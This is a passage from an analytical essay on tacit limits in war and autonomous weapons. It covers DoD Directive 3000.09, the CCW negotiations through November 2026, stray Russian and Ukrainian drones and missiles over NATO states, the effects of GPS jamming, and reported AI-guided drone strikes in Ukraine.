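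This is a strong case, and people who argue that a machine will break limits because it lacks political context tend to overlook it. One weakness is that an angry or ambitious person who can change the machine's files can still change its limits. MacArthur could not fly every bomber himself, but a commander like him with access to the geofence could move the line for every drone at once. Requiring a second person to approve each change would help, and so would a record of changes that the commander cannot erase.

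The other weakness is that a machine follows its file even when the file is wrong. A pilot who sees a red cross on the roof can break off an attack that the target list allows, but a drone will do so only if someone has programmed it to respond to red crosses.

The argument also assumes that the machine cannot rewrite its own instructions. Diplomats at the CCW talks considered this. In the December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention, including by learning as it goes. (GGE on LAWS stands for the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

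### What stays out of the file

Some limits form only after the war has begun. Staff officers who notice one can add it to the no-strike list if the target database already has a category for it. The database may not have one for sites where foreign engineers work, for example, because it may record what each building produces and how thick its roof is, but not who is inside. The officers then have to review every entry before they can give the new limit to a machine, which keeps attacking in the meantime.

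Two sides may also draw the same limit in different places. Both might agree, if asked, that capitals are off limits, but one might mean the area inside the ring road while the other includes a power station 40 kilometres away that lights the city. The first side's drones could then obey their geofence and still, in the enemy's eyes, attack the capital. When NATO used cruise missiles against the Bosnian Serbs in 1995, no list of limits would have caught the problem, because NATO's planners did not think they were crossing one.

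Leaders would also prefer not to record some limits. A written ban on striking the enemy capital could leak to a parliament that wants the war fought harder. Writing the ban down also makes it more awkward to drop and leaves a document behind if something goes wrong. Washington and Moscow both kept quiet about the Soviet pilots in Korea, and neither could easily have given a machine a rule about them without writing down that they were there.

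An enemy may also be able to read the limits recorded in a machine. If a drone comes down intact, its memory can contain the boundary, and an enemy who finds it learns exactly where his air-defence batteries will be safe. He also learns that the other side means to spare his capital, and he has better reason to believe the file than a speech. A government might even want him to find it. Encryption can keep the file secret, but a file that nobody else can read cannot reassure the enemy.

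Vague orders can be useful when given to people. A general told to "be careful near the capital" can adapt to events, and his government can disown him afterwards. Software has to treat each coordinate as either permitted or forbidden. A government that wants to keep a limit vague must therefore put a person in charge of each attack near it, or keep its autonomous weapons well away.

### The American directive

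The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security notes that the phrase has no agreed definition. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings.

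Other parts of the directive are closer to the devices described above. An autonomous weapon has to complete its attacks within the period and area that its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected, and if it is on an uncrewed aircraft and loses contact, it must not pick new ones. The line between the two types is not always clear. In the example of the scattered tanks, according to Just Security, it is uncertain whether drones that search for the individual tanks are still attacking the group that the commander approved.

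The directive also requires people who use such weapons to follow the law of war and their rules of engagement, the orders on when and against whom a force may fight. A president who wanted to spare an enemy capital would normally say so in those orders. The directive's stated aim is to reduce "unintended engagements", which it defines as attacks on people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. A stray strike on a sanctuary would count as one. The definition mentions neither escalation nor tacit limits, but because it depends partly on what the commander intended, it can cover a political limit that the law of war does not contain.

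A new version is overdue. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary that a hurried revision could shorten testing or weaken commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that the government had published nothing by late September, after the deadline. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so outsiders can still check only the 2023 text.

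### The Red Cross and the UN draft

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot predict and those that target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Something that becomes a target only through its use or location, such as a bus, is more likely to have become civilian again by the time of the strike. A report by the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022) adds limits on how long, how far and on what scale such weapons may operate.

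Besides protecting civilians, these proposals would protect some tacit limits. Under the rule about military objectives by nature, an autonomous weapon could not attack a bridge, a power station or a railway yard, and the sides in a war have often observed unspoken limits on attacking such places. But the rule would still allow it to attack a military radar in the middle of the enemy's capital.

The December 2025 draft from the CCW talks is the nearest thing to an official list of the five devices. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out alone. They should also keep the weapon within "a defined perimeter" and make sure they can switch it off in time or that it can disable itself. Most of these limits are phrased as what states "should" do. The outright bans mostly restate what the law of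 war already forbids, such as targeting civilians.

An earlier draft of the text had called for weapons whose effects are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected in January that the December draft had dropped this wording. By July a similar requirement was back, and the ICRC urged governments to keep it. Then, according to a Washington Post investigation cited by Tan, American and Russian diplomats had the words "predictable" and "reliable" deleted on the last day of the September talks. A requirement that people review targets chosen by AI before an attack was also deleted, as was one on ethical considerations. Each of the two delegations brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

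The experts adopted their weakened report by consensus on 4 September. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a meeting the following week, Austria's delegate complained that important paragraphs had been deleted at the last minute but still called the report a solid basis for a treaty. The Russian delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted to let each state decide the forms of human control.

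The deletion of "predictable" and "reliable" may be the greatest loss for tacit limits. In the repeated game, a limit survives accidents only if they are rare, so a rule that made weapons more reliable would have helped every limit, including those nobody had thought of when the diplomats wrote the rule.

### What Geneva decided in November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva for five days and ended on Saturday 21 November. Its members had to decide whether to turn the experts' work into a treaty. Decisions require consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

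Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording of a proposal changed during the final night of talks. He plainly favours a treaty, but his account is detailed. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", with no mention of whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

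The conference therefore gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an instrument by consensus. States will decide only afterwards whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. The United States had argued for voluntary norms. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

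Both descriptions are partly true. The CCW had discussed these weapons for more than a decade, and the experts now have to produce an instrument, which they did not have to do before. But either the United States or Russia can still veto the result, and these talks are unlikely to produce a new international rule on autonomous weapons before 2029.

### Lawful attacks that break a limit

Neither the December 2025 draft nor the ICRC's August paper mentions escalation. Both deal with the law of war and ethics, and the ICRC's paper also covers human rights. The perimeter in the draft is meant to reduce harm to civilians. The ICRC's May 2021 position did list the danger of escalation among its reasons for concern, but the rules it proposed, like these two texts, were about people and objects that the law protects.

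A strike can therefore satisfy all of these rules and still break a tacit limit. Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys an air-defence radar in the enemy's capital at night and hurts no civilians. The radar is a military objective by nature, the weapon stayed inside its perimeter, and a commander had set both the target and the perimeter, so nobody has done anything wrong under the draft. But if both sides had been sparing each other's capitals, the strike breaks that limit and makes the war more dangerous.

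A general treaty could not reasonably list such limits, because they are unspoken and specific to particular wars. It could still help after an accident. The December draft would require states to investigate and report incidents with autonomous weapons, but only those that may involve violations of international law, and the mechanisms it calls for are internal to each state. No one would have to investigate the strike on the radar, and the enemy would learn that the weapon had malfunctioned only if the government that launched it chose to tell him.

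## Drones that strayed into NATO territory

NATO territory is the main sanctuary in the war in Ukraine. Much of the equipment that Western governments give Ukraine passes through Poland and Romania, as supplies for the United Nations force in Korea once passed through Pusan, and Russia has not openly attacked the depots, railways and airfields there. NATO has also kept to a limit, since its aircraft do not fire at Russian missiles and drones over Ukraine. The sanctuary is partly explicit, because Article 5 of NATO's treaty makes an armed attack on one member an attack on all. But the treaty has no clause about a drone that crashes in Latvia because it was jammed, so governments have had to decide how to interpret each crossing.

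### Two missiles in 2022

On 9 March 2022 the Indian air force accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile flew about 124 kilometres across Pakistani territory in under four minutes and came down near the town of Mian Channu. It had no warhead and hurt nobody, but Pakistani radar operators could not have known it was unarmed. Both countries have nuclear weapons. Pakistan announced the crash the next day. A day later India blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and called the accident deeply regrettable. Pakistan had reportedly prepared to fire a similar missile back, but held off because something about the launch looked wrong.

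India was right that the launch was unintended but had left out part of the cause. In August 2022 it dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure. Pakistan had asked for a joint inquiry and never got one. Still, India admitted the launch within two days, faster than the United States in 1950, which took eleven days to admit strafing a Soviet airbase. It also helped that the two countries were at peace and that firing a single missile fits no sensible plan of attack.

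On 15 November 2022, during one of Russia's heaviest missile attacks on Ukraine up to then, the second missile hit a grain-drying site in Przewodów, a Polish village about six kilometres from the Ukrainian border, and killed two men. Early news reports blamed Russia, citing an American intelligence official, and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, called it a Russian attack on NATO. Within hours President Biden said the missile's path made a launch from Russia unlikely. The next day Polish and NATO leaders said it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile fired at an incoming Russian one. Zelensky insisted at first that it was not Ukrainian.

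Ukraine denied its accident to a friendly country, although India had admitted its own to an enemy. The denial did little harm because Poland's allies had tracked the missile themselves and did not want to punish Ukraine. Radar can show who fired a missile without an admission, but it is much less help in showing whether they meant to. Intent was hardly in question at Przewodów, because Ukraine had no apparent reason to bomb a Polish grain dryer. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said that Russia bore the ultimate responsibility because it had started the war. Governments in the Baltic states have since said much the same about Ukrainian drones.

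### About twenty drones over Poland

Stray Russian drones were a familiar problem on NATO's border by 2025. Romania had been finding drone fragments on its side of the Danube since 2023, after Russian attacks on the Ukrainian ports across the river. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones*, published by the Polish research institute OSW, lists a Russian Shahed attack drone that crashed in Latvia in September 2024 and two Gerberas, a cheaper Russian type, that entered Lithuania in July 2025, one of them carrying explosives. All three were probably on their way to Ukraine.

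On the night of 9 September 2025, about twenty Russian drones crossed into Poland during a large attack on Ukraine. Polish and Dutch fighter jets shot down three or four of them, the first time in the war that NATO aircraft had fired at Russian drones over allied territory. Many of the drones were unarmed Gerberas, which Russia uses as decoys. A house in the village of Wyryki lost its roof, and Polish newspapers later reported that a missile from a Polish F-16 had probably caused the damage. Poland called for consultations under Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which any member can do when it feels threatened, and NATO started extra air patrols along its eastern edge.

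Nobody outside Russia knows whether it meant the drones to enter Poland. Russia said it had not planned to attack targets in Poland, and it offered to talk. Belarus said jamming had pushed the drones off course and that it had warned Poland about them. President Trump said the incursion could have been a mistake, and Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, replied that it was not. The number of drones is weaker evidence of a plan than it seems, because the same jamming could have diverted all of them. The warning from Belarus is consistent with either an accident or a plan that included an excuse.

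### Ukrainian drones in the north

Ukrainian drones have strayed into NATO territory too. This was rare in the Baltic states at first, with the first case in Estonia in August 2025, according to OSW, but it became frequent from March 2026. Ukraine had stepped up its attacks on Primorsk and Ust-Luga, Russian ports on the Gulf of Finland that load much of the country's oil, and the drones had to fly close to Finland and the Baltic states to reach them. The table draws on OSW and on *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026) from Meduza, an independent Russian news site.

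| Date in 2026 | Country | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Lithuania | A drone crashed near Lake Lavysas, and Lithuanian radar had not seen it coming |
| 25 March | Latvia and Estonia | One drone crashed in the Krāslava district of Latvia, and another hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power plant |
| 29 March | Finland | Two drones came down in the south-east |
| 1 April | Finland | Border guards found a drone on a frozen lake |
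| 7 May | Latvia | Two drones entered the country, and one hit an empty oil tank in Rēzekne |
| 15 May | Finland | Helsinki Airport closed for hours over a drone that, the armed forces later decided, had never entered Finland |

The incident at Rēzekne led to the fall of Latvia's government. The town is nearly 50 kilometres from the Russian border, and Latvians wanted to know why nobody had stopped the drones. The defence minister, Andris Sprūds, resigned on 10 May. The prime minister, Evika Siliņa, resigned within days because her coalition had lost its majority, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Europe hit by stray Ukrainian drones* (2026). Elections were four months away, so the coalition may have been fragile already.

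Nobody had died at Rēzekne, and the drone belonged to a country that Latvia supports. In the experiments with officers and students of strategy, people were angry at the enemy over deaths, whereas Latvians were angry at their own government for failing to protect the country's airspace. That anger pushes a government to shoot sooner rather than to retaliate, though either can lead to trouble.

Two more incidents followed in May, according to the Jamaica Gleaner. On 19 May a Romanian fighter based in Lithuania shot down a Ukrainian drone over southern Estonia. The next day an unidentified drone entered Lithuania, and people in Vilnius took shelter in underground car parks. It was the first time since the war began that residents of a NATO and EU member's capital had been told to take shelter. The military lost contact with the drone and had to search for it.

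By December, Ukrainian drones had crossed into Estonia 39 times over 12 days, and six had fallen on Estonian territory, according to the defence minister, Martin Herem, cited in Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). Most of the others stayed for only minutes. Over the same period, Ukraine sent thousands of drones against targets in Russia near Estonia. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than about 2% of them strayed into Estonia.

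The 39 crossings fell on only 12 days, an average of more than three a day. If they had been independent accidents scattered at random between late March and late November, they would have fallen on about 36 different days. Ukraine attacks in waves, which explains some of the clustering, and shared routes and shared jamming may explain the rest.

The true number is probably higher. Herem said that Estonian radar detects objects below 100 metres only occasionally, and on 24 August someone found wreckage near Aakre from a drone that had arrived unnoticed.

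### How a drone ends up in the wrong country

A long-range attack drone of this kind follows a list of points loaded before launch. The autopilot compares the drone's estimated position with the line to the next point and steers back toward that line. The estimate usually comes from navigation satellites about 20,000 kilometres up, whose signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground. Jamming drowns out those signals with a stronger transmission on the same frequencies. Spoofing imitates them, so the receiver calculates a false position.

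A jammed drone has to navigate by its speed and compass. Over the roughly 800 kilometres from northern Ukraine to Ust-Luga, a two-degree heading error puts it 28 kilometres off course, and the port is only about 30 kilometres from Estonia.

Spoofing can move a drone further, because the autopilot itself steers the drone off course. Suppose a drone is flying north, 30 kilometres east of the Estonian border, when false signals place it 40 kilometres further east than it is. The autopilot steers west to correct the apparent error. The drone ends up 10 kilometres inside Estonia, while its navigation system shows it on course. A geofence would not help, because the software would check the boundary against the same false position.

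The drone cannot detect that it has crossed a border. A camera that recognised the ground might have kept it out of Estonia, but political information would not have. Herem also mentioned people setting the wrong route and Russian air defences damaging drones without destroying them, neither of which involves satellites.

After the incident at the Rēzekne oil tank, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted the drones from their targets in Russia. Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, later said the same about drones in the Baltic states generally. Diverting a drone to protect a port only requires making it miss, wherever it goes next. Steering one to a chosen town in Latvia is harder, because an operator would have to know roughly where the drone was and feed it a chosen navigation error until it arrived. Neither minister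 is reported to have released recordings of the false signals.

Estonia's figures fit careless jamming better than deliberate steering. If Russia had wanted to send Ukrainian drones into Estonia, it could presumably have diverted more than 39 out of thousands, and it probably wouldn't have let most of them leave within minutes. The figures don't rule out a few deliberate diversions. Ukraine also has an obvious interest in saying that Russia steered the drones on purpose, since that shifts the blame for the wreckage to Moscow.

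### When an enemy can push a machine over the line

The theory of tacit limits assumes that whoever crosses a line either decided to or made a mistake. Jamming adds a third possibility, that the enemy of the drone's owner caused the crossing. Jamming can mislead a human crew too, but a pilot can look out of the window or ask somebody on the radio, whereas a drone under radio silence cannot contact anyone.

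This undermines the usual remedy for accidents, a limited penalty that removes the benefit of crossing deliberately. If Latvia penalised Ukraine for every stray drone, for example by holding up military aid, Russia could easily hurt Ukraine by diverting more drones. But if Latvia never held Ukraine responsible, Ukraine would have little reason to accept longer and safer routes. The Baltic governments have taken a middle position, blaming Russia for the war and the jamming while also pressing Ukraine to be more careful. In May, Hanno Pevkur, then Estonia's defence minister, told the Ukrainians to keep their drones "as far from NATO territory as possible".

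Ukraine can reduce the number of crossings by routing drones farther from the border. If the sideways error of a jammed drone is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 kilometres, 2.3% of jammed drones on a route 30 kilometres from the border would cross it. Moving the route to 45 kilometres would cut that to 0.13%, or about one in 740. But a drone bound for the port of Ust-Luga has to finish its flight about 30 kilometres from Estonia, whatever route it takes. Ukraine and Estonia both know that some drones will cross as long as the port is a target.

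The same thing can happen to Russian drones. Ukraine jams and spoofs them, and one that loses its way near the Danube or the Bug may come down in Romania or Poland. In that case, Russia chose to fly close to a NATO border and Ukraine chose to jam, but neither chose the crossing, and the wreck looks the same as it would after a deliberate one.

### Whose drone, and whose fault

Governments have treated similar crossings very differently depending on whose machine it was.

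| Response | Ukrainian drones | Russian drones and missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation from the owner | Ukraine apologised to Finland (March 2026) | Russia denied having aimed at Poland (September 2025) |
| Protest | Latvia summoned a Russian diplomat (May 2026) | NATO's members held Russia fully responsible (August 2026) |
| Consultation | Lithuania investigated jointly with Ukraine (March 2026) | Poland called on its allies under Article 4 (September 2025) |
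| Shootdown | Over Estonia (May 2026) | Over Poland (September 2025) |

After two Ukrainian drones entered Latvia on 7 May, the Latvian foreign ministry protested to Russia. It summoned the Russian chargé d'affaires and told him that Moscow was creating risks for the whole region by continuing the war. The ministry could point out that the drones had come from Russian territory. OSW describes this response as general policy in the Baltic states, whose governments stress the aggressor's responsibility and treat Ukraine as acting in self-defence.

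The policy is easy to defend on moral grounds, and it has probably kept the accidents from damaging relations with Ukraine. It is less useful for maintaining a tacit limit. Russia avoids little blame by keeping its own drones out of Latvia if it is also blamed for Ukrainian ones. And a Russian official who hears a protest after every crossing can't easily tell which crossings Latvia regards as serious.

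Russian pro-war channels on social media claim that the Baltic states and Finland quietly let Ukraine fly drones through their airspace. Meduza found no independent confirmation, and Latvia rejected the accusation. By the autumn Russian officials were making it too. Николаев (2026), in *Украинские дроны почти 40 раз нарушали воздушное пространство Эстонии*, reports for Russian state television that Dmitry Polyansky, Russia's envoy to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, had accused Estonia of providing its airspace for attacks on north-western Russia. According to a linked headline from 30 November, the Russian foreign ministry said that Russia would take Estonia's hostile actions into account in its military planning.

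Most of what is known about the flights is evidence against the charge that Estonia opened a corridor for drones. One would expect drones to fly the whole length of a corridor, but most of the recorded ones crossed the edge of Estonian airspace for a few minutes, often over Lake Peipus or the Gulf of Narva. Ukraine told Estonia that it had not planned routes through Estonian airspace, and Herem said that the surviving parts of the drones had given no reason to doubt this. An exception is a drone that entered Estonia near Krabi on 11 November after flying over Lithuania and Latvia, a route close to the one a corridor would follow. Herem said that nobody had a confirmed explanation for it.

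Some drones cannot be traced to an owner with confidence. In March 2022, a day after the Indian missile, a Soviet-built drone the size of a small jet flew over Romania and Hungary and crashed in Zagreb, the capital of Croatia. Russia and Ukraine each denied that it was theirs. In August 2026 a drone crossed from Romania into Bulgaria and exploded near an international gas pipeline. CBS News' *NATO fighter jet shoots down drone in Romania near border with Ukraine* (2026) reports that Ukraine denied targeting Bulgaria, which leaves open whether the drone was Ukrainian. In September Norway's prime minister said that a drone linked to Russia had nearly hit the plane bringing Zelensky to Norway. KUNC's *Russian drones suspected of infiltrating NATO airspace* (2026) reports this claim but does not explain how the drone was traced.

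When a drone's owner is unknown, a government cannot tell which side to penalize and is tempted to rely on what it already believes. A Baltic official who sees an unidentified drone come from the east suspects Russian provocation, and a Russian official who sees one come from the west suspects Estonian collusion.

### From watching to shooting

For the first years of the war, NATO's members mostly watched stray drones and collected the wreckage afterwards. In September 2025 Romanian pilots followed a Russian drone through Romanian airspace and decided not to fire. That changed in 2026, when two NATO fighters shot down a drone over Latvia in June. In July Romania shot one down for the first time, after it had come within about 60 miles of Bucharest. On 16 August a Spanish F-18 shot down another that had entered from Moldova. Its debris fell on empty land near the Ukrainian border. By the autumn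 the Spanish detachment in Romania had an alert every two days, according to Voxeurop's *An alert every two days* (2026).

PBS News' *NATO jets shoot down drone in Lithuania* (2026) reported on 15 September that a NATO fighter had shot down a drone in Lithuania and that nobody knew where it had been launched. So when the pilot destroyed it, nobody had established whether it belonged to an enemy or a friend.

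Shooting at whatever crosses the border has been one of the less escalatory rules in practice, although the theory of automatic responses suggests it would be dangerous. The drones have no crews, and the debris usually falls on the territory of the side that fired. Russia did not retaliate for the drones it lost over Poland in 2025, which fits Lin-Greenberg's finding that losing a drone is less provocative than losing a crew. Ukraine had apologised for its stray drones, so it could hardly object to losing one. A government also does not need to judge intent before shooting, because it would destroy an armed drone over its own towns whether or not somebody had sent it there on purpose.

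Attempts to shoot drones down sometimes fail. Euronews' *‘A restless and difficult night’ in the Baltics* (2026) reports that NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot one down over Lithuania on the night of 11 November, when four drones and dozens of suspected weather balloons were moving from Belarus towards the border. Herem said that keeping Estonia's anti-drone weapons ready around the clock would take more than 1,000 people all year, and that calling up reservists for this in peacetime would be unreasonable.

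Holding fire is sometimes the better choice. On 1 September Estonian radar picked up about a dozen drones near the border during a Ukrainian attack on north-western Russia. When one turned towards the city of Narva, Estonia put its air defences on alert and sent up Turkish fighters. The drone turned back without crossing the border. Half an hour later a second drone entered south-eastern Estonia and left without doing damage, according to Myronyshena (2026), in *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*. If Estonian gunners had fired at the first drone as it approached, they would have been shooting into Russian airspace.

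### The missiles of November 2026

Cruise missiles are also uncrewed and fly to set coordinates much as these drones do, but they are faster and carry far larger warheads. Russian cruise missiles had been crossing into Poland for years. YAC News, a campaigning outlet that links to Polish and international reports, describes how the crossings grew in *Russian missiles hit Poland again, Tusk rejects any accident* (2026). In December 2023 a missile spent less than three minutes in Polish airspace. In March 2024 another went one or two kilometres in. On 30 July 2026 a Kh-101 with a substantial explosive charge flew about 100 kilometres into Poland and blew a crater ten metres wide in a field.

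NATO's members met over the July missile and the incidents in Romania on 12 August. They said Russia bore full responsibility, according to *NATO firmly condemns Russia for violating Romanian, Polish airspace* (Dumitrescu, 2026). That statement would hold whether these were accidents or attacks, which may be why all the members could agree to it.

In September Tusk told the Polish parliament that Russia was planning drone and missile strikes on countries that support Ukraine and would present them as accidents. He said the strikes were meant to paralyse NATO and show that Article 5 "exists only in theory", according to NPR's *Poland's prime minister warns of Russian 'accidental' attacks on Ukraine's allies* (2026). The intelligence behind the warning is secret. The logic is sound even if the intelligence was poor, because dozens of genuine accidents make it easier to pass off a deliberate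 crossing as another one.

In the early hours of 20 November, three objects fell at separate sites in south-eastern Poland during a mass attack on Ukraine. Nobody was hurt. The Polish defence minister first spoke of two missiles and a jet-powered drone. Even with the wreckage, the government took three days to establish that all three were missiles. Meduza's *All three ‘flying objects’ that fell in Poland turned out to be* (2026) reported that experts had found debris from Kh-101 cruise missiles at every site, and that all the missiles had been built near Moscow since the start of October.

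Tusk called it a deliberate provocation, and his defence minister said that Russia was attacking Poland by way of Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group that follows the war daily, agreed. NV's *Kremlin seeks to normalize attacks as Russian Kh-101 missile fall 35 km* (2026) summarises its case. One missile fell about 35 kilometres from Nowa Dęba on the day allied defence ministers were visiting. Some 6,000 troops were rehearsing at Nowa Dęba for a possible mission to Ukraine after a ceasefire.

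How much is the timing worth? The exercise lasted 14 days. Suppose that a deliberate strike would certainly have come on the visitors' day, while an accident could have happened on any of the 14. Somebody who started with a 20% suspicion that Russia would do this on purpose should then raise it to

0.20/(0.20 + 0.80 × 1/14) = 0.78.

Somebody who started at 5% would reach only 42%. Different starting points may explain much of the disagreement between Tusk and President Trump, who had said a day before the missiles fell that Putin had been landing drones and "a couple of little missiles, by mistake" in Poland. The calculation also favors ISW, because people would have found a missile suspicious on any day of the exercise, not just that one.

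The number of missiles is better evidence of a deliberate act than the date, since in earlier cases they had come singly. But the three were new, came from the same plant and flew on the same night, so a shared fault or jamming could explain them. The distance from the exercise is also ambiguous, since a missile that lands 35 kilometres from a camp was either not aimed at it or was meant as a warning. A deliberate act seems more likely than not, mainly because a second armed incursion came less than four months after the first and Russia had done nothing visible to prevent it. However, the public evidence would not convince a determined sceptic.

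In 2022, India told Pakistan within two days what had happened and later punished the officers responsible. The Kremlin, by contrast, had made no public comment by the afternoon of 20 November. Governments have often kept quiet about real accidents, so silence doesn't prove intent, but a government that wanted others to believe the incident was an accident would have had good reason to say so.

### Whether the sanctuary has weakened

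NATO territory has remained a sanctuary in the most important respect, because Russia has not openly bombed the routes that carry weapons to Ukraine, which matter far more to the war than a field near Biłgoraj. Poland's foreign minister, Radek Sikorski, accuses Russia of sending saboteurs and "death squads", but even if he is right, Russia has kept to methods it can deny.

The limits of the sanctuary have shifted, however. In September 2025 Poland called for Article 4 consultations over about twenty drones, many of them without warheads. ISW noted that Poland had not done the same after the missiles of November 2026, though NATO held an emergency meeting on 23 November. ISW fears that each incursion that passes without a joint response raises the threshold at which the alliance will react to the next one. Something similar happened on the Yalu, where both sides came to treat an occasional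 chase across the river as less than a breach, and that narrower limit lasted until the end of the war. The new limit in NATO territory is harder to identify because the violations have grown from incursions lasting minutes to impacts that leave craters.

The incidents have continued. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Kh-101s, a helicopter, and drones* that on the night before 24 November the Polish military authorised shooting down a Russian drone but held fire when it turned east. On 27 November another drone briefly entered Latvia. Cole (2026) reports in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* that Latvia sent up an interceptor drone, which returned without identifying the intruder's origin.

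Nearly all of these machines flew to coordinates that a person had entered, so they are much better evidence about navigation and how governments react to wreckage than about weapons that pick their own targets. Most public information about them comes from governments that have taken a side in the war. Apart from Przewodów, the best-known crossings have killed nobody, so it is unclear how a government would respond if a stray Russian drone hit a block of flats.

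The biggest threat to the limit may now be the proposed remedy. On 2 December Sikorski asked NATO's foreign ministers to consider destroying Russian missiles and drones before they land in allied countries. Naharnet's *Poland urges NATO to destroy Russian missiles and drones before they land* (2026) quotes him as saying that the alliance should anticipate threats, "not just wait for them". ISW had suggested an agreement with Ukraine to hit such targets in Ukrainian airspace. That would prevent minor damage in Poland and perhaps save some lives. It would also end NATO's simple practice, which has held since 2022, of not firing at Russian weapons over Ukraine. The new rule would depend on which missiles are heading for Poland, and Russia could neither see nor check it. The United States responded the same day by warning against letting the war spread, according to PBS News' *Rubio warns against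 widening the Ukraine war as Poland seeks missile shootdowns* (2026).

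## Weapons and software that chose their own targets

When a drone strays over Latvia, it has missed a target that a person picked. With an autonomous weapon, a person decides roughly where it goes, but software decides what it hits there. Reports of such weapons killing people in Ukraine became public only in 2026. Self-copying code, such as Stuxnet and NotPetya, has a longer record. The difference between these two that matters most for a limit is that Stuxnet checked what kind of machine it had reached before doing damage, and NotPetya did not.

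### Ten drones near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* revealed a Ukrainian test from two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew to the front near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. They cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked what they found. At least two soldiers died, according to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026).

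The story comes from one man, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who told it at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers two years*. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, meaning everything in a chosen area. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that the drones sent back no video and that his company has not repeated the trial. Without video from the drones, the count of the dead must rest on other observations of the area.

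Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Its official position, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), is that it fields no weapons that select and attack targets without a person. This position is a weak reason to disbelieve Kokhanovskyy, because Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has since said that the armed forces are testing such systems in Crimea.

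If Kokhanovskyy's description is accurate, the test limited where the drones could strike but not what they could strike. "Everything" includes a wounded soldier, a soldier trying to surrender, a medic and a villager who never left, all of whom the law of war protects. Better recognition software would not help them if its only task was to find people. If 5% of the people in the area are protected and each of ten drones hits a different person at random, the chance of hitting at least one protected person is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If half the people are protected, it is about 99.9%.

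So whether the attack was lawful depended mostly on where an officer drew the area and who was in it. There may have been almost no civilians in a field that two armies were fighting over, though wounded men are common in such places. The test does not seem to have crossed a tacit limit on targets, since both armies were already killing soldiers at the front with drones every day.

### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

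In the second case, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. The attack left wreckage, and the New York Times reported in August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone that killed them. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators.

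The drone was a Molniya, which looks like a small model aeroplane. It carried a camera but no antenna for contacting an operator, and it flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. It contained an Nvidia minicomputer of a type that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer was unencrypted, so the experts could see the terrain pictures the drone navigated by and code that showed what kinds of target it was trained to recognise.

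The missing antenna proves little, because a pre-programmed drone doesn't need one either. The recognition code is much better evidence, but outsiders have to rely on the experts' account of it. The newspaper's reporters photographed the computers from two drones, but not from the one that killed the three people. Still, Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, had reported three days before the strike that Russia was using an autonomous Molniya in the region in large numbers, so officials did not come up with the claim after the deaths.

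Operators had sent the drone to that petrol station. Its software, whose training had included propane tanks, was supposed to pick out a target on the final approach. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded close by, where people were sheltering.

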